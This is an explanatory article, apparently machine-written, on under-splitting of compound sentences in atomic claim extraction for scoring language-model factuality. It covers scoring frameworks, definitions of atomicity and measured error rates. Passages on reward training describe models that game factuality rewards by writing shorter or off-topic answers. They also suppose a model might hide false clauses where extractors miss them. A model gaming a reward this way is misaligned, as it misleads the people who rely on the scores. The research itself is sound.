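# Under-splitting of compound sentences in atomic claim extraction

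## How answers are scored claim by claim

Under-splitting is an error in the automatic fact-checking of text that language models write. Most such systems break an answer into short claims, check each claim against outside evidence, and report the share that the evidence supports. Under-splitting occurs when a system extracts a sentence with several assertions as a single claim. The checker then gives one verdict to all of them, even if some are true and others false. Researchers use these scores to compare models, so the error can distort a comparison. Some also use the scores as a training signal, so the error could affect how a model learns to write.

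### From an answer to a score

The usual procedure is called "decompose-then-verify". It extracts claims from an answer, retrieves evidence, verifies the claims, and tallies the results. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) call it the dominant framework for checking long answers in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*.

Suppose someone asks a language model about the history of a clinic, and the answer includes this sentence: "Ada Brandt, who trained in Vienna, founded the clinic in 1952 and ran it until 1970." Brandt and the clinic are invented, but suppose she did found it in 1952 and run it until 1970, and that she trained somewhere other than Vienna. The sentence has three parts, each an assertion that could be true or false independently of the others, and only the part about Vienna is false.

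The extractor is the model or program that turns the answer into a list of claims. It is usually a language model given written instructions, often with a few worked examples. *CREDENCE* (2026), an extraction framework, prompts the model to split compound sentences, keep every named entity and put one claim on each line. Many extractors process an answer one sentence at a time but also receive the neighbouring sentences, because each claim has to make sense on its own. For example, a reader can't check "ran it until 1970" without knowing who ran what.

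A retrieval component then searches for evidence on each claim separately, either in a fixed collection such as Wikipedia or on the open web, and returns a handful of passages. The verifier, normally another language model, uses those passages to label the claim as supported or not. Some systems use a finer scale. *FARCA* (2026), a method for training models on factual feedback, converts the verifier's output into a number between −1 (the evidence contradicts the claim) and 1 (the evidence supports it).

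For the Brandt sentence, a good extractor and an accurate verifier would produce this:

| Extracted claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Ada Brandt trained in Vienna. | Not supported |
| Ada Brandt founded the clinic in 1952. | Supported |
| Ada Brandt ran the clinic until 1970. | Supported |

The simplest way to combine the verdicts is to compute factual precision, the number of supported claims divided by the number of claims extracted from the answer. Here, it is two thirds.

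### Why the claim became the unit

The method took its present shape in 2023, when *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues) asked language models for short biographies and examined what they contained. ChatGPT's biographies averaged about 35 separate facts each and 4.4 per sentence, and 40% of the sentences mixed facts that Wikipedia supported with facts that it did not. A yes-or-no verdict on a whole biography, or even on one sentence, would have lost most of this detail.

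Earlier researchers had tried to solve this problem in two ways. Some added a third label for partial support, but annotators can easily disagree about where "partial" begins. Others counted a text as supported only if every piece of information in it was supported. That rule is clear, but it ignores how much of an unsupported text is, in fact, supported. Min and colleagues give the example of two answers, one with 66.7% of its facts supported and the other with 10.0%. Both score zero under the strict rule.

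Their alternative was to score what they called atomic facts, short sentences that each convey one piece of information. (Deciding what counts as one piece turns out to be hard.) For an answer *y* and a knowledge source *C*, the score is

f(y) = (facts in *y* that *C* supports) / (all facts in *y*),

and a model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts that it did not decline to answer. Two choices in this definition matter later. Every fact has the same weight, so a wrong film title costs as much as a wrong nationality. And the score measures support from a named source, in their case Wikipedia, which is a little different from truth: a correct fact that Wikipedia omits counts against the model.

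Human annotators produced the first FActScores. One group corrected lists of facts drafted by the model InstructGPT, and a second group checked each fact against Wikipedia, at a cost of about $4 per biography. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and the search-based PerplexityAI 71.5%. Min and colleagues then automated the process. InstructGPT split the text into facts, a retrieval system fetched five passages from the person's Wikipedia page, and another language model answered "True or False?" for each fact. For each of the three models scored, the best automated version came within two percentage points of the human figure.

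A verifier can misjudge individual facts and still produce a close total, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. As a verifier, ChatGPT judged more individual facts correctly than a smaller model based on LLaMA. But its totals were further off for two of the three models being scored, because it mostly erred in one direction, labelling unsupported facts as supported.

Scoring claim by claim also shows where in a sentence the error lies and makes it easier to find the right source for each piece, as Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*. But they found that the score depends on the extractor as well as on the text. When they ran several extraction methods over the same biographies, the FActScores changed. One method yielded an average of 20.0 claims per biography that were faithful to the original sentences, and another yielded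 42.3. A low or high score may therefore reflect the splitting as much as the model that wrote the text.

Whole answers are still scored alongside individual claims. OpenAI's chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports both. For the company's o3 model, 12.7% of claims were incorrect, while 22.0% of answers contained at least one major incorrect claim. For gpt-5-thinking, the figures were 4.5% and 4.8%. The answer-level rate may matter more to a reader deciding whether to rely on an answer, but the claim-level rate gives a much finer view of how much of the text is wrong.

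### VeriScore and the verifiable claim

Biographies are easy to score because nearly every sentence states something a person could look up. Other answers contain advice, opinions, hypothetical cases and figures of speech. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives the example of an answer that likens the plant pigment betacyanin to a superhero's cape. FActScore extracts everything, and so does SAFE, a 2024 method that reuses FActScore's splitting prompt and checks claims with Google. Each would turn the comparison into a claim, look for evidence and probably lower the model's score when it found none.

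VeriScore's extractor keeps only verifiable claims. Its instructions are to leave out stories, personal experiences, subjective statements and suggestions, and to write claims that each describe a single event or state, with any necessary time and place. It receives the target sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, plus the question if there was one. If the sentence has nothing to check, the extractor returns "No verifiable claim." The extractor produced 2.31 claims per sentence from GPT-4's continuations of passages from recent non-fiction books, and 0.03 from GPT-4's fiction.

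Song and colleagues asked three raters to compare VeriScore's claim lists with SAFE's. They told the raters to prefer the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore is designed to produce. Only 26 of the 360 judgments favoured SAFE. This is good evidence that VeriScore's filter works, but it doesn't test whether either extractor splits compound sentences correctly.

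Each claim then becomes its own Google query, and the verifier receives up to ten results, mostly titles and short snippets. A claim counts as supported only if the results support everything in it. VeriScore labels every other claim "unsupported", whether the results contradict it or are inconclusive. Human annotators who labelled 320 claims using the search results found 55% supported, 2.8% contradicted and about 42% inconclusive, so unsupported claims are far more often inconclusive than contradicted.

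FActScore measures precision alone, so a model can score well by writing very little. VeriScore also takes length into account, so a single safe sentence no longer gets a full score. An answer's VeriScore is the harmonic mean of precision and a measure of recall, which is the number of supported claims divided by a target *K* and capped at 1. *K* is the median number of claims in answers of that type.

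### From a score to a reward

A score that a machine can compute can also guide training. In reinforcement learning, the model under training, called the policy, writes several answers to the same question. A reward function gives each answer a number, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that answers scoring above the group's average become more likely and those below it less likely. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, built a reward of this kind from VeriScore's counts of supported and total claims. The original VeriScore took about two minutes per answer, a serious obstacle because training needs a great many answers. They brought the time below five seconds by running extraction, search and verification in parallel. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) saves computation in another way. It trains a 14-billion-parameter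 extractor on claims from a 72-billion-parameter model, then uses the smaller model during the policy's training.

When the score is used as a reward, training can reinforce consistent flaws in the scoring. Chen and colleagues found early on that rewarding precision alone led to shorter, less detailed answers, since one correct fact is much easier to produce than fifty. The model could also score well by drifting off topic. Asked who Leon Wildes is, it replied that he is an immigration attorney, then gave many correct facts about immigration law. Their final reward therefore includes terms for detail and relevance, and they report that factual precision rose by an average of 23.1 percentage points across six benchmarks.

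*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt five factuality training methods on one base model and found that none improved significantly on the untrained model, except in two results on long answers. Its version of Chen and colleagues' method used only a tenth of the published training, so it does not refute the original result. But it showed the same kind of weakness, with 36% of the model's biographies containing claims that were supported but irrelevant to the prompt. *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tried a VeriScore reward as a baseline. The average VeriScore of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 61.5 to 68.0, while that of Qwen3-4B fell from 60.6 to 59.9.

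### When the sentence stays whole

Suppose the extractor returns the Brandt sentence whole, as a single claim that gets one search and one verdict. If the verifier applies VeriScore's rule correctly, the verdict is "not supported", and the two true parts get no credit. But the search may well return good evidence for the founding and the years in charge, and the verifier may overlook the error about Vienna. The verdict is then "supported", and the false part gets full credit. Precision for the sentence is therefore either zero or one, when it should be two thirds.

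This is under-splitting, where the extractor returns a claim with two or more parts instead of separate claims with one part each. The result is a merged claim, and if at least one of its parts is true and at least one is false, as in the Brandt sentence, it is also a mixed claim. Wanner and colleagues illustrate the same failure with a deliberately silly sentence about the mathematician Charles Babbage, from which a poor extractor produces the claim that he was "a philosopher and food critic". Song and colleagues noticed it in a working system, where the small open model they had trained as a cheap extractor occasionally put several pieces of information into one claim when GPT-4 separated them.

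The opposite error, over-splitting, produces claims that are trivial or have lost the context that gave them meaning. For instance, SAFE once extracted the claim "3.2 is a number." Telling an extractor to split sentences more finely can therefore replace under-splitting with over-splitting.

The harm from under-splitting depends on how often extractors leave compound sentences whole and which single label the verifier tends to give a claim that is partly true and partly false. If mixed claims often pass, a policy might learn during training to write sentences like the one about Brandt, with the false part in a clause that the extractor fails to detach.

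## What makes a claim atomic and when a sentence may be split

To count how often extractors leave compound sentences whole, a researcher needs a rule for how many parts a sentence has, and there is no agreed rule. Counting three parts in the Brandt sentence means treating "founded the clinic in 1952" as a single assertion. But Brandt could have founded the clinic in another year, so the date could count as a separate part, and so could the end date of 1970, which makes five parts. Only the part about Vienna is false, so counting five parts instead of three raises factual precision from two thirds to four fifths, although the text and the facts are the same.

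### Competing definitions

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification*, define an atomic claim as an indivisible minimal fact about a property of an individual or a relationship between individuals. They give it four properties:

- Indivisibility: nobody can break the claim into simpler ones without losing meaning.
- Semantic integrity: it holds enough information to rule out ambiguity or conflict with the original.
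- Verifiability: it is worth checking, which excludes opinions and common knowledge.
- Context independence: a reader can judge it without the surrounding text.

Indivisibility favours short claims, while semantic integrity and context independence favour longer ones, and the definition leaves annotators to decide how to balance them. Zhang and colleagues' annotators extracted 4,956 claims from 2,484 factual sentences in Chinese answers, or about two per sentence. Min and colleagues got more than twice as many per sentence from ChatGPT's biographies, although biographies may contain more facts per sentence.

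Wanner and colleagues split much more finely, with two ideas from philosophy. Bertrand Russell held that the simplest facts give an individual a property or relate individuals to each other. Donald Davidson proposed in 1967 that a sentence about an action describes an event, and later writers turned his analysis into a list of short statements about that event. "Song Kang-ho was born in Gongju, South Korea in 1967" then becomes, leaving out the country,

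∃e [birth(e) ∧ born(e, Song) ∧ in(e, Gongju) ∧ in(e, 1967)].

In words, there was an event *e*, it was a birth, Song was the person born, it happened in Gongju, and it happened in 1967. The place and the date are now separate statements, each of which someone can check.

Wanner and colleagues split 21 sentences by hand in this way and used them as worked examples for an extractor. They also split a GPT-4 sentence about Alfred Hitchcock's death and legacy into 15 claims, with separate claims for the month, day and year. Their own extractor returned 8 claims for that sentence and FActScore's returned 6, both well short of the ideal.

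Other definitions lie in between. *FactLens* (Mitra, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for checking claims piece by piece, defines an atomic claim as having one relation between a subject and an object. Its example of a claim that fails is that the International Olympic Committee was established on June 23, 1895, in Paris, because it gives both a date and a place. This is also a mixed claim, since Paris is right but the year was 1894. *CREDENCE* allows at most one independently verifiable assertion per claim, but doesn't count a list of nouns such as "Paris and Berlin" as a second one. An extractor that returned "The clinic treated miners and dockers" would therefore be at fault under Wanner and colleagues' definition but not under that of *CREDENCE*. Error rates from different studies are comparable only if the studies count parts in the same way.

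Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, put a number on the size of a claim:

atomicity = log₂(number of single facts in the claim).

A claim with one fact scores 0, two facts score 1, four score 2 and sixteen score 4. The Brandt sentence scores about 1.6 with three facts and 2.3 with five. The name is confusing because a higher value means a coarser claim, while Wanner et al. and Mitra et al. use "high atomicity" for a claim that is well split. The scale also has a −1 level for claims that are partly trivial, such as "String exists", extracted from a sentence about a poetry collection called *The String*.

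To build test claims of known size, Lu and colleagues started with the facts that human annotators had written for FActScore, which they set at level 0. They then merged claims in pairs to form each higher level, up to level 4. This scale measures how many facts a claim combines, but it doesn't define a single fact, because level 0 is whatever FActScore's annotators treated as one. With retrieved evidence, one verifier was most confident on single facts, another on claims with two facts, and a third on claims with four, so the finest split didn't always produce the most confident verification.

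### Three tests for a split

Whichever definition an extractor follows, three questions help to show whether a particular split is legitimate:

1. Does the sentence entail each part alone? (A sentence entails a part if the part must be true whenever the sentence is.)
2. Do the parts together entail the sentence?
3. Could one part be false while the others are true?

If the sentence doesn't entail one of the parts, the extractor has added a claim the writer didn't make. If the parts together don't entail the sentence, the split has lost some of its meaning. If no part could be false while the others are true, the parts are one assertion in different words. The three-way split of the Brandt sentence has none of these problems.

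Pommeret, Gerald and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Atomic Propositions Help Weak Extractors*, give a mathematical version of the idea that a split must not add anything. Take two simple statements, "The cat is in the kitchen" and "The dog is in the kitchen". Each can be true or false, which gives four possible situations, or "worlds". If W is the set of all worlds and Cont(φ) is the set in which a statement φ is true, the information content of φ is

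I(φ) = −log₂(|Cont(φ)| / |W|).

"The cat and the dog are in the kitchen" is true in one of four possible worlds, so it carries 2 bits. "The cat is in the kitchen" is true in two, so it carries 1 bit, and extracting it from the longer sentence is safe because it contains less information. "The cat or the dog is in the kitchen" is true in three and carries only about 0.4 bits, so extracting "The cat is in the kitchen" from it adds information that the original sentence doesn't contain.

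Pommeret and colleagues prove that a statement is atomic exactly when it is equivalent to a clause, which in logic means simple statements or their negations joined by "or". A sentence can be split by rewriting it as clauses joined by "and", then cutting only at each "and".

The whole recipe is necessary because comparing amounts of information is not enough. "Neither the cat nor the dog is in the kitchen" carries 2 bits, and "The cat is in the kitchen" carries 1, but nobody should extract the second from the first. Logic also doesn't determine where to stop splitting. "The clinic opened in 1952" can be split into "The clinic opened in 1952 or earlier" and "The clinic opened in 1952 or later". The original entails both, together they entail the original, and either could be false while the other is true, but no fact-checker would want them as separate claims. The three questions can expose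 a bad split, but only a convention can settle how finely to split.

Working extractors often have no such safeguards. The training prompt for Pommeret and colleagues' own extractor has rules about pronouns and repeated subjects but none about "or". The rules in *Rule-Based Approaches to Atomic Sentence Extraction* (Kamana, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) split at both "and" and "or". *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025), a study of how far language models rely on supplied text, prompts the model to remove both words and rewrite the sentence. Either approach could turn "The cat or the dog is in the kitchen" into two claims that the writer never made.

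### Where a second part can hide

"And" is the most obvious sign that a sentence has a second part, but English has many others. *Discourse-Aware Text Simplification* (Niklaus, Cetto and colleagues, 2023) sorts them by grammatical construction and gives 35 rules for splitting sentences that contain them. Two earlier systems had 76 and 136 rules, but neither had any for lists of nouns, participial phrases or prepositional phrases. The table illustrates the main constructions using the Brandt clinic.

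| Construction | Example | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| Joined verbs | Brandt founded the clinic and ran it. | She founded it; she ran it |
| Joined clauses | Brandt ran the clinic and her brother kept the accounts. | She ran it; he kept the accounts |
| List of nouns | The clinic treated miners and dockers. | It treated miners; it treated dockers |
| Relative clause | Brandt, who trained in Vienna, ran the clinic. | She trained in Vienna; she ran the clinic |
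| Appositive (a noun phrase that renames another) | Brandt, a surgeon, ran the clinic. | She was a surgeon; she ran the clinic |
| Participial phrase | Having trained in Vienna, Brandt ran the clinic. | She trained in Vienna; she ran the clinic |
| Causal clause | The clinic closed because the city cut its grant. | It closed; the city cut the grant; the cut caused the closure |
| Time clause | The clinic closed after Brandt retired. | It closed; she retired; the closure came later |
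| Date and place | The clinic opened in Graz in 1952. | It opened in Graz; it opened in 1952 |
| Qualifier | Brandt ran a free clinic. | She ran a clinic; the clinic was free |

Assertions in relative clauses, appositives and participial phrases are easy to miss because these structures present them as background. Kamana and colleagues' extractor dropped the second name from the sentence "Maria Johanna Görtz, also known as Jeanette Görtz, was a Swedish artist," and they counted this as an error. But their hand-made reference list has the whole sentence as one atomic item, although it gives an alias, a nationality and a profession. Their guidelines allowed one state or event per item, so the reference item also seems under-split.

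"The clinic closed because the city cut the grant" reports two events and a causal link between them. Both events may have happened without the cut causing the closure, so an extractor that returns only the events leaves the link unchecked. Niklaus and colleagues avoid this by recording how the short sentences produced by a split relate to each other, for example as cause and effect, and which of them carries the main point.

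The causal link also depends on the events. If the clinic is still open, the claim that it closed and the claim that the cut caused the closure are both false. Parts are therefore not always independent in both directions.

The same applies to dates and places. Wanner and colleagues split the sentence about Song Kang-ho into five claims: he was born, he was born in Gongju, he was born in South Korea, he was born in 1967, and Gongju is in South Korea. Three would have been enough, because his birth in Gongju, his birth in 1967 and Gongju's location in South Korea together imply the other two. They deliberately don't require the claims to be independent, only that the sentence makes each one. The drawback is that basic facts, which are rarely wrong, make up more of the score.

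### When splitting changes the meaning

Some sentences look like items in the table but have only one part, or have parts that an extractor can't copy word for word. "Marie and Pierre met" has only one part, although it resembles "The clinic treated miners and dockers". Splitting it into "Marie met someone" and "Pierre met someone" loses the fact that they met each other. Splitting it into "Marie met Pierre" and "Pierre met Marie" keeps that fact but states it twice, because the two claims are equivalent.

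*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026), a framework for scoring factuality, instructs its extractor to keep such inseparable conjunctions intact. Its instructions for checking extracted claims include a related case, "A standard water molecule is composed of two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom." Extracting "A water molecule is composed of two hydrogen atoms" from this true sentence produces a false claim, because "composed of" introduces a complete list. The extracted claim would be true if it used "contains" instead of "is composed of".

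In a conditional, neither half is an assertion. Mitra and colleagues give the example of a forecast that sales will reach 30 million if growth stays the same as the year before. An extractor that returns "Growth stayed the same" has turned a condition into a claim. Some conditionals can still be split. "If the grant ends, the clinic will close and the staff will leave" becomes two claims, as long as each keeps the "if" clause. "If the grant ends or the roof fails, the clinic will close" also becomes two. But "If the grant ends and the roof fails, the clinic will close" must stay whole, because the clinic might stay open if only one of these happens.

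Negation reverses the usual roles of "and" and "or". "The drug did not reduce both pain and swelling" leaves open which of the two it failed to reduce, so the sentence doesn't entail "The drug did not reduce pain." "The drug did not reduce pain or swelling" normally means that it reduced neither, which gives two separate claims. An extractor that splits at every "and" and never at "or" will wrongly split the first sentence and fail to split the second.

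A sentence that reports speech can be split only into claims about what was said. "The minister said that the bridge was safe and the tolls were fair" yields two claims about what the minister said, and none about the bridge or the tolls themselves. Under Liu and colleagues' instructions, the act of reporting is the main fact. The verifier then checks whether the minister said it, so a false statement counts as supported if the answer attributes it correctly. The verb also affects whether the report can be split. If the minister denied that the bridge was safe and the tolls were fair, the denial might concern only one of them.

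The word "only" adds a second claim to a sentence. "Only Marie attended" means that Marie attended and that nobody else did, and either could be false while the other is true. An extractor that returns just "Marie attended" omits the second claim. "The drug works only in adults" likewise splits into a claim that it works in adults and a claim that it doesn't work in anyone else, but never into "The drug works."

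A percentage describes a particular group. "Of the patients over 65, 40% recovered" doesn't entail that 40% of all patients recovered, and the overall rate might be very different. If an extractor drops the age group from the claim, it can't fix the error by adding a separate claim that some patients were over 65, because a reader of both claims still couldn't tell which patients had the 40% recovery rate.

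It is harder to decide whether "in mice" can be dropped. On Davidson's analysis, "The compound shrank tumours in mice" describes an event in which the compound shrank tumours, so it entails "The compound shrank tumours." But most readers would take the shorter claim to be about patients, and a search engine might well return evidence about patients. In the present tense, the entailment itself fails, because "The compound shrinks tumours in mice" is a general statement about mice and doesn't imply that the compound shrinks tumours in general. Dropping a detail is safest when the sentence reports one particular event. For example, Liu and colleagues accept "Alice played for Team B" as an extract from "Alice played for Team B in 2008".

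### Qualifiers that add and qualifiers that limit

Deleting a qualifier and checking what remains is a better test of whether it can be split off than grammar alone, which can't separate "in 1952" from "in mice" because both are prepositional phrases. Without its date, "Brandt founded the clinic in 1952" becomes a weaker claim that is still true if the original was. The date adds a part, so it can have its own claim. But removing "public" from "Public universities in Germany offer tuition-free education", another of Liu and colleagues' examples, extends the claim to every university in the country. "Public" therefore limits the claim and must stay attached, as must "might", "most" and "if".

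A claim with a limiting qualifier is still atomic, even if it is long. "Of the patients over 65 who took the higher dose, 40% recovered" contains one claim, while "Brandt, a surgeon, retired" contains two.

Only some adjectives and relative clauses can be split off as separate claims. A French mathematician is French and is a mathematician, so "French" can be its own claim. A successful producer may not be successful at anything else, so Wanner and colleagues wrote "He is successful at being a producer" instead of "He is successful." In "Brandt, who trained in Vienna, ran the clinic", the relative clause adds information about someone the reader can already identify, but in "Patients who smoked recovered slowly", it limits the claim to some of the patients. English usually sets off the first kind of clause with commas.

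Even careful people also drop qualifiers when they split sentences by hand. A sentence used by Wanner and colleagues describes *The Host* as the highest-grossing film in Korean history at the time. Their handwritten list of claims omits "at the time", so a verifier with current box-office figures might reject a claim the original writer never made.

Sometimes the limit itself is wrong. If the tumour experiment used rats, "The compound shrank tumours in mice" is false only because it names the wrong animal. An extractor could isolate that error by writing two claims, "The compound shrank tumours in an animal experiment" and "The animals were mice". The word "animal" still keeps the first claim from sounding as if it were about people.

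### Errors that resemble under-splitting

An extractor that under-splits a sentence still passes all the content to the verifier, but the content gets too few verdicts, whereas omitted content never reaches the verifier. The two errors can produce the same score: precision is 100% if the extractor leaves out Brandt's training in Vienna, because the two remaining claims are true, and also if it keeps the sentence whole and the verifier accepts it. Only comparing the claims with the original sentence shows which error occurred. For instance, Kamana and colleagues record a "coordination error" in which their extractor reduced "She taught herself to draw and began selling cartoons while still in high school" to a claim about drawing, which is an omission because the cartoons are missing.

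A claim can have only one part and still be useless because it has lost its context. Mitra and colleagues give the example "The school's nickname is Bearcats", extracted from a passage that named the school one sentence earlier. Lost context seems harder to grade automatically than a missed split. In their tests on artificial examples, a language model's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.40 for atomicity, but only 0.14 for whether a claim had enough context.

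Over-splitting can also create new errors. *CLATTER* (2025), a method for detecting unsupported statements, gives its model an example that splits "A blue motorcycle parked by paint chipped doors" into claims that include "the doors are paint". *CLATTER* rejects a whole statement if even one piece lacks support in the evidence, so that one bad claim could cause it to reject an accurate description.

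A long list of claims doesn't guarantee that the extractor has split a sentence properly. FActScore's extractor returned nine claims for a sentence about the mathematician John Nash, and several repeat an earlier claim with a detail added: that Nash earned two degrees in mathematics, that he earned them from the Carnegie Institute of Technology, and that he earned them there in 1948. An error in the year would make one of the nine claims false, while an error in the university would make three false. Wanner and colleagues point out that each longer claim depends on the details it repeats, which makes an error difficult to locate.

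### TriQua's base facts and qualifiers

TriQua, which appeared in August 2026, is designed to split sentences finely without losing context. Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with the sentence "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million excluding overseas departments." VeriScore keeps all of this in one claim, so a wrong year makes the whole claim unsupported. RefChecker, which extracts triples of subject, relation and object, produces a separate claim that France has a population of 64.5 million, without the year or the exclusion.

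TriQua stores a base triple, (France, has population of, 64.5 million), and attaches the year and the exclusion as qualifiers. The search query contains the whole structure, and so does the verifier's prompt. If the evidence doesn't support the fact, the verifier has to list every component that failed. The base triple counts as one unit and each qualifier as another, so a fact with *m* qualifiers has *m* + 1 units. The score is

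TriQuaScore = (supported units) / (all units),

after the removal of duplicates. The Brandt sentence would probably give three base triples and two date qualifiers, for a score of four fifths.

Liu and colleagues tested TriQua on 157 ChatGPT biographies that human annotators had scored for FActScore. Across five language models, TriQua's scores differed from the human scores by 0.079 to 0.085 on average, 4–10% less than VeriScore's. When they kept the same extracted facts but gave each one a single verdict that covered its qualifiers, the average difference rose to 0.092–0.101. This suggests that the benefit comes from scoring qualifiers separately. But it may partly reflect the choice of reference scores, because the human scores are also based on finely split facts and a finer measure should come closer to them.

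TriQua also preserved meaning fairly well in a harder set of GPT-4 answers on many subjects. One of the two language models used as judges rated 98.5% of TriQua's facts as entailed by the source text, compared with 97.0% for VeriScore and 92.9% for RefChecker. VeriScore did better on context, with 98.0% of its claims understandable on their own, compared with 95.4% for TriQua. But for short claims that came with their evidence, checking the claim without splitting it worked best. Liu and colleagues found that TriQua could be too strict, because a single failed component was enough to reject a whole claim.

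A deeper problem is that TriQua uses the same kind of qualifier for details that add a part and details that limit one. One worked example in its prompt defines a convex function, with "A real-valued function is called convex" as the base triple and the geometric condition as a qualifier. If an answer got the condition backwards, the verifier could mark only the qualifier as wrong, and the answer would receive half credit for a false definition. Half credit makes sense when Brandt did found the clinic but in a different year, but it makes less sense here because the writer never claimed the base triple without its condition.

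## How often extractors leave compound claims whole

Recent under-splitting rates for model-based extractors mostly fall between 2% and 15%, but they are hard to compare. Some are percentages of claims and others are percentages of sentences. Studies also differ in whether human readers, language models or programs that analyse grammar decide which claims have more than one part. A reader who counts an attached date as a separate claim will find far more merged claims than a program that looks only for extra clauses.

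### Human readers and model judges

One simple method is to compare the number of claims an extractor returns with the number in a human list. In *Factcheck-Bench*, a benchmark built from ChatGPT's answers, the automatic extractor returned fewer claims than the human annotators for 18 of 277 sentences, or 6.5%. A shorter list may mean that the extractor merged two claims or that it left one out. Equal counts don't rule out merging, because a redundant claim can make up for a merged one in the total.

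The human list may also be too coarse. The Wikipedia test set in *CREDENCE* contains sentences that Wikipedia editors had rewritten as two shorter ones. One of the rewritten sentences lists two posts for the politician Mladen Lorković, Foreign Minister and Minister of the Interior. An extractor returned a separate claim for each post, so it split more finely than the editor did.

Another option is to use a language model as a judge. Magomere and colleagues trained a small extractor with a reward that depended partly on judgments from Llama-3.3-70B. A claim scored zero if the judge did not classify it as a single complete sentence making one verifiable proposition. The reward used the geometric mean of the claims' scores, so one failure reduced this part of the reward to zero for the whole list. This strongly encouraged splitting, but the scores don't measure the rate of under-splitting, because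 a claim could also fail for being incomplete or impossible to check. Model judges may not be very reliable here anyway, since Mitra and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.40 between model and human ratings of atomicity.

Magomere and colleagues also had three people rate the claims that four extractors produced from 429 sentences. The raters judged whether each claim was verifiable, faithful to the original and clear, and whether each list of claims was complete and free of repetition. The Brandt sentence would meet all five criteria even if left whole, so high ratings aren't evidence that an extractor splits properly.

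### A grammar check

*CREDENCE*, which appeared in June 2026, automates the count with a dependency parser, a program that works out how the words in a sentence depend on each other, such as which noun is the subject of which verb. It flags a claim if the parse contains any of these:

- two clauses joined by a word such as "and" or "but", each with its own subject
- an adverbial clause, such as one that begins with "because" or "after"
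- a relative clause with its own subject.

The subject of a relative clause can apparently be "who" or "which", since one of the flagged examples is a claim about a vaccine "which was tested on 3,200 volunteers". Applied to sentences about the Brandt clinic, these rules should give the following results:

| Claim | Parts | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|
| Brandt ran the clinic and her brother kept the accounts. | 2 | Yes |
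| The clinic closed because the city cut its grant. | 3 | Yes |
| Brandt, who trained in Vienna, ran the clinic. | 2 | Yes |
| Brandt founded the clinic and ran it. | 2 | No |
| Brandt, a surgeon, ran the clinic. | 2 | No |
| The clinic treated miners and dockers. | 2 | No |
| The clinic opened in Graz in 1952. | 2 | No |
| If the grant ends, the clinic will close. | 1 | Yes |

The check misses four of the seven merged claims and wrongly flags the conditional, which has only one part. Real claims contain these constructions in different proportions from the table, so the table can't be used to estimate how often the check is wrong in practice.

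*CREDENCE* tested its check against hand annotations of 200 outputs from two of its extractors. The annotators agreed with 94.2% of the check's flags (precision), and the check caught 89.5% of the violations they found (recall). Most of the misses were verbs joined without a second subject, as in "founded the clinic and ran it". Most of the false alarms were long noun phrases that the parser mistook for joined clauses. In a separate sample of 200 claims, the check had a false-positive rate of 4%, against 19% for a simple search for "and", "but", "because" and "so".

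If those figures hold generally, correcting for the check's mistakes hardly changes a rate. The corrected rate is

(flagged rate × precision) / recall,

which turns 6.6% into 6.9%. But the annotators were judging violations of *CREDENCE*'s own rule, which deliberately allows lists of nouns. A recall of 89.5% under that rule could be much lower under a stricter one.

### The rates in CREDENCE

The researchers ran four extractors with the same prompt on three sets of compound sentences. The table shows the percentage of extracted claims that the check flagged before a separate repair step.

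| Extractor | Wikipedia (1,000) | News (1,000) | Social media (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.6% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-3-12b | 3.9% | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| Phi-3-mini | 4.7% | 5.2% | 13.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6% | 7.4% | 8.7% |

The prompt included explicit instructions to write single, simple sentences and to split compound ones, so the models failed to follow instructions when they left compound claims whole. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on every set. The other three are small models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters, and stronger ones have appeared since. Small extractors still matter because they take less compute to run during training.

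The choice of test sentences affects the result. The researchers built the social-media set around the connectives "and", "but", "because" and "so", and their prompt shows how to split at each of these. Gemini 2.5 Flash had no flagged claims on that set but had some on Wikipedia, where "because" appears in 1.2% of the sentences, compared with 72% in the social-media set. The model may handle the constructions in its prompt better than relative clauses and asides, which the prompt never mentions. The results can't confirm this, because *CREDENCE* gives one overall rate for each model and test set, with no breakdown by sentence structure.

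The extractor is prompted to split "A because B" into A and B, which removes the causal link. This loss doesn't trigger a flag, so it can occur even when no "because" sentences are flagged.

The baseline was a program that only cuts text into sentences, without a language model. The check flagged 52–56% of those sentences, so all four extractors do far better than leaving sentences whole would.

That baseline also gives a rough idea of how much the check misses. Wikipedia editors had split every sentence in the Wikipedia set in two, so a program that leaves those sentences whole under-splits almost every time. Yet the check flags only a little over half of its output. If the check also missed almost half of Qwen3-8B's merged claims, the model's rate on Wikipedia would be about 12% instead of 6.6%. This is a rough guess because the sentences an extractor fails to split may differ from those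 an editor chooses to split. But it suggests that the rates in the table are too low by more than the recall figure implies.

These figures would be higher under a finer definition of a part, because the check doesn't count the nouns in a list, or the dates, places and other details attached to a verb, as separate parts.

### From claims to sentences

A rate per claim looks smaller than the same failures counted per sentence. Suppose an extractor returns *k* claims per sentence and each has the same independent probability *r* of being flagged. The probability that a sentence produces at least one flagged claim is

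1 − (1 − r)^k.

With 2.5 claims per sentence, the 2.6% rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash on Wikipedia becomes 6.4%, and the 6.6% rate for Qwen3-8B becomes 15.7%.

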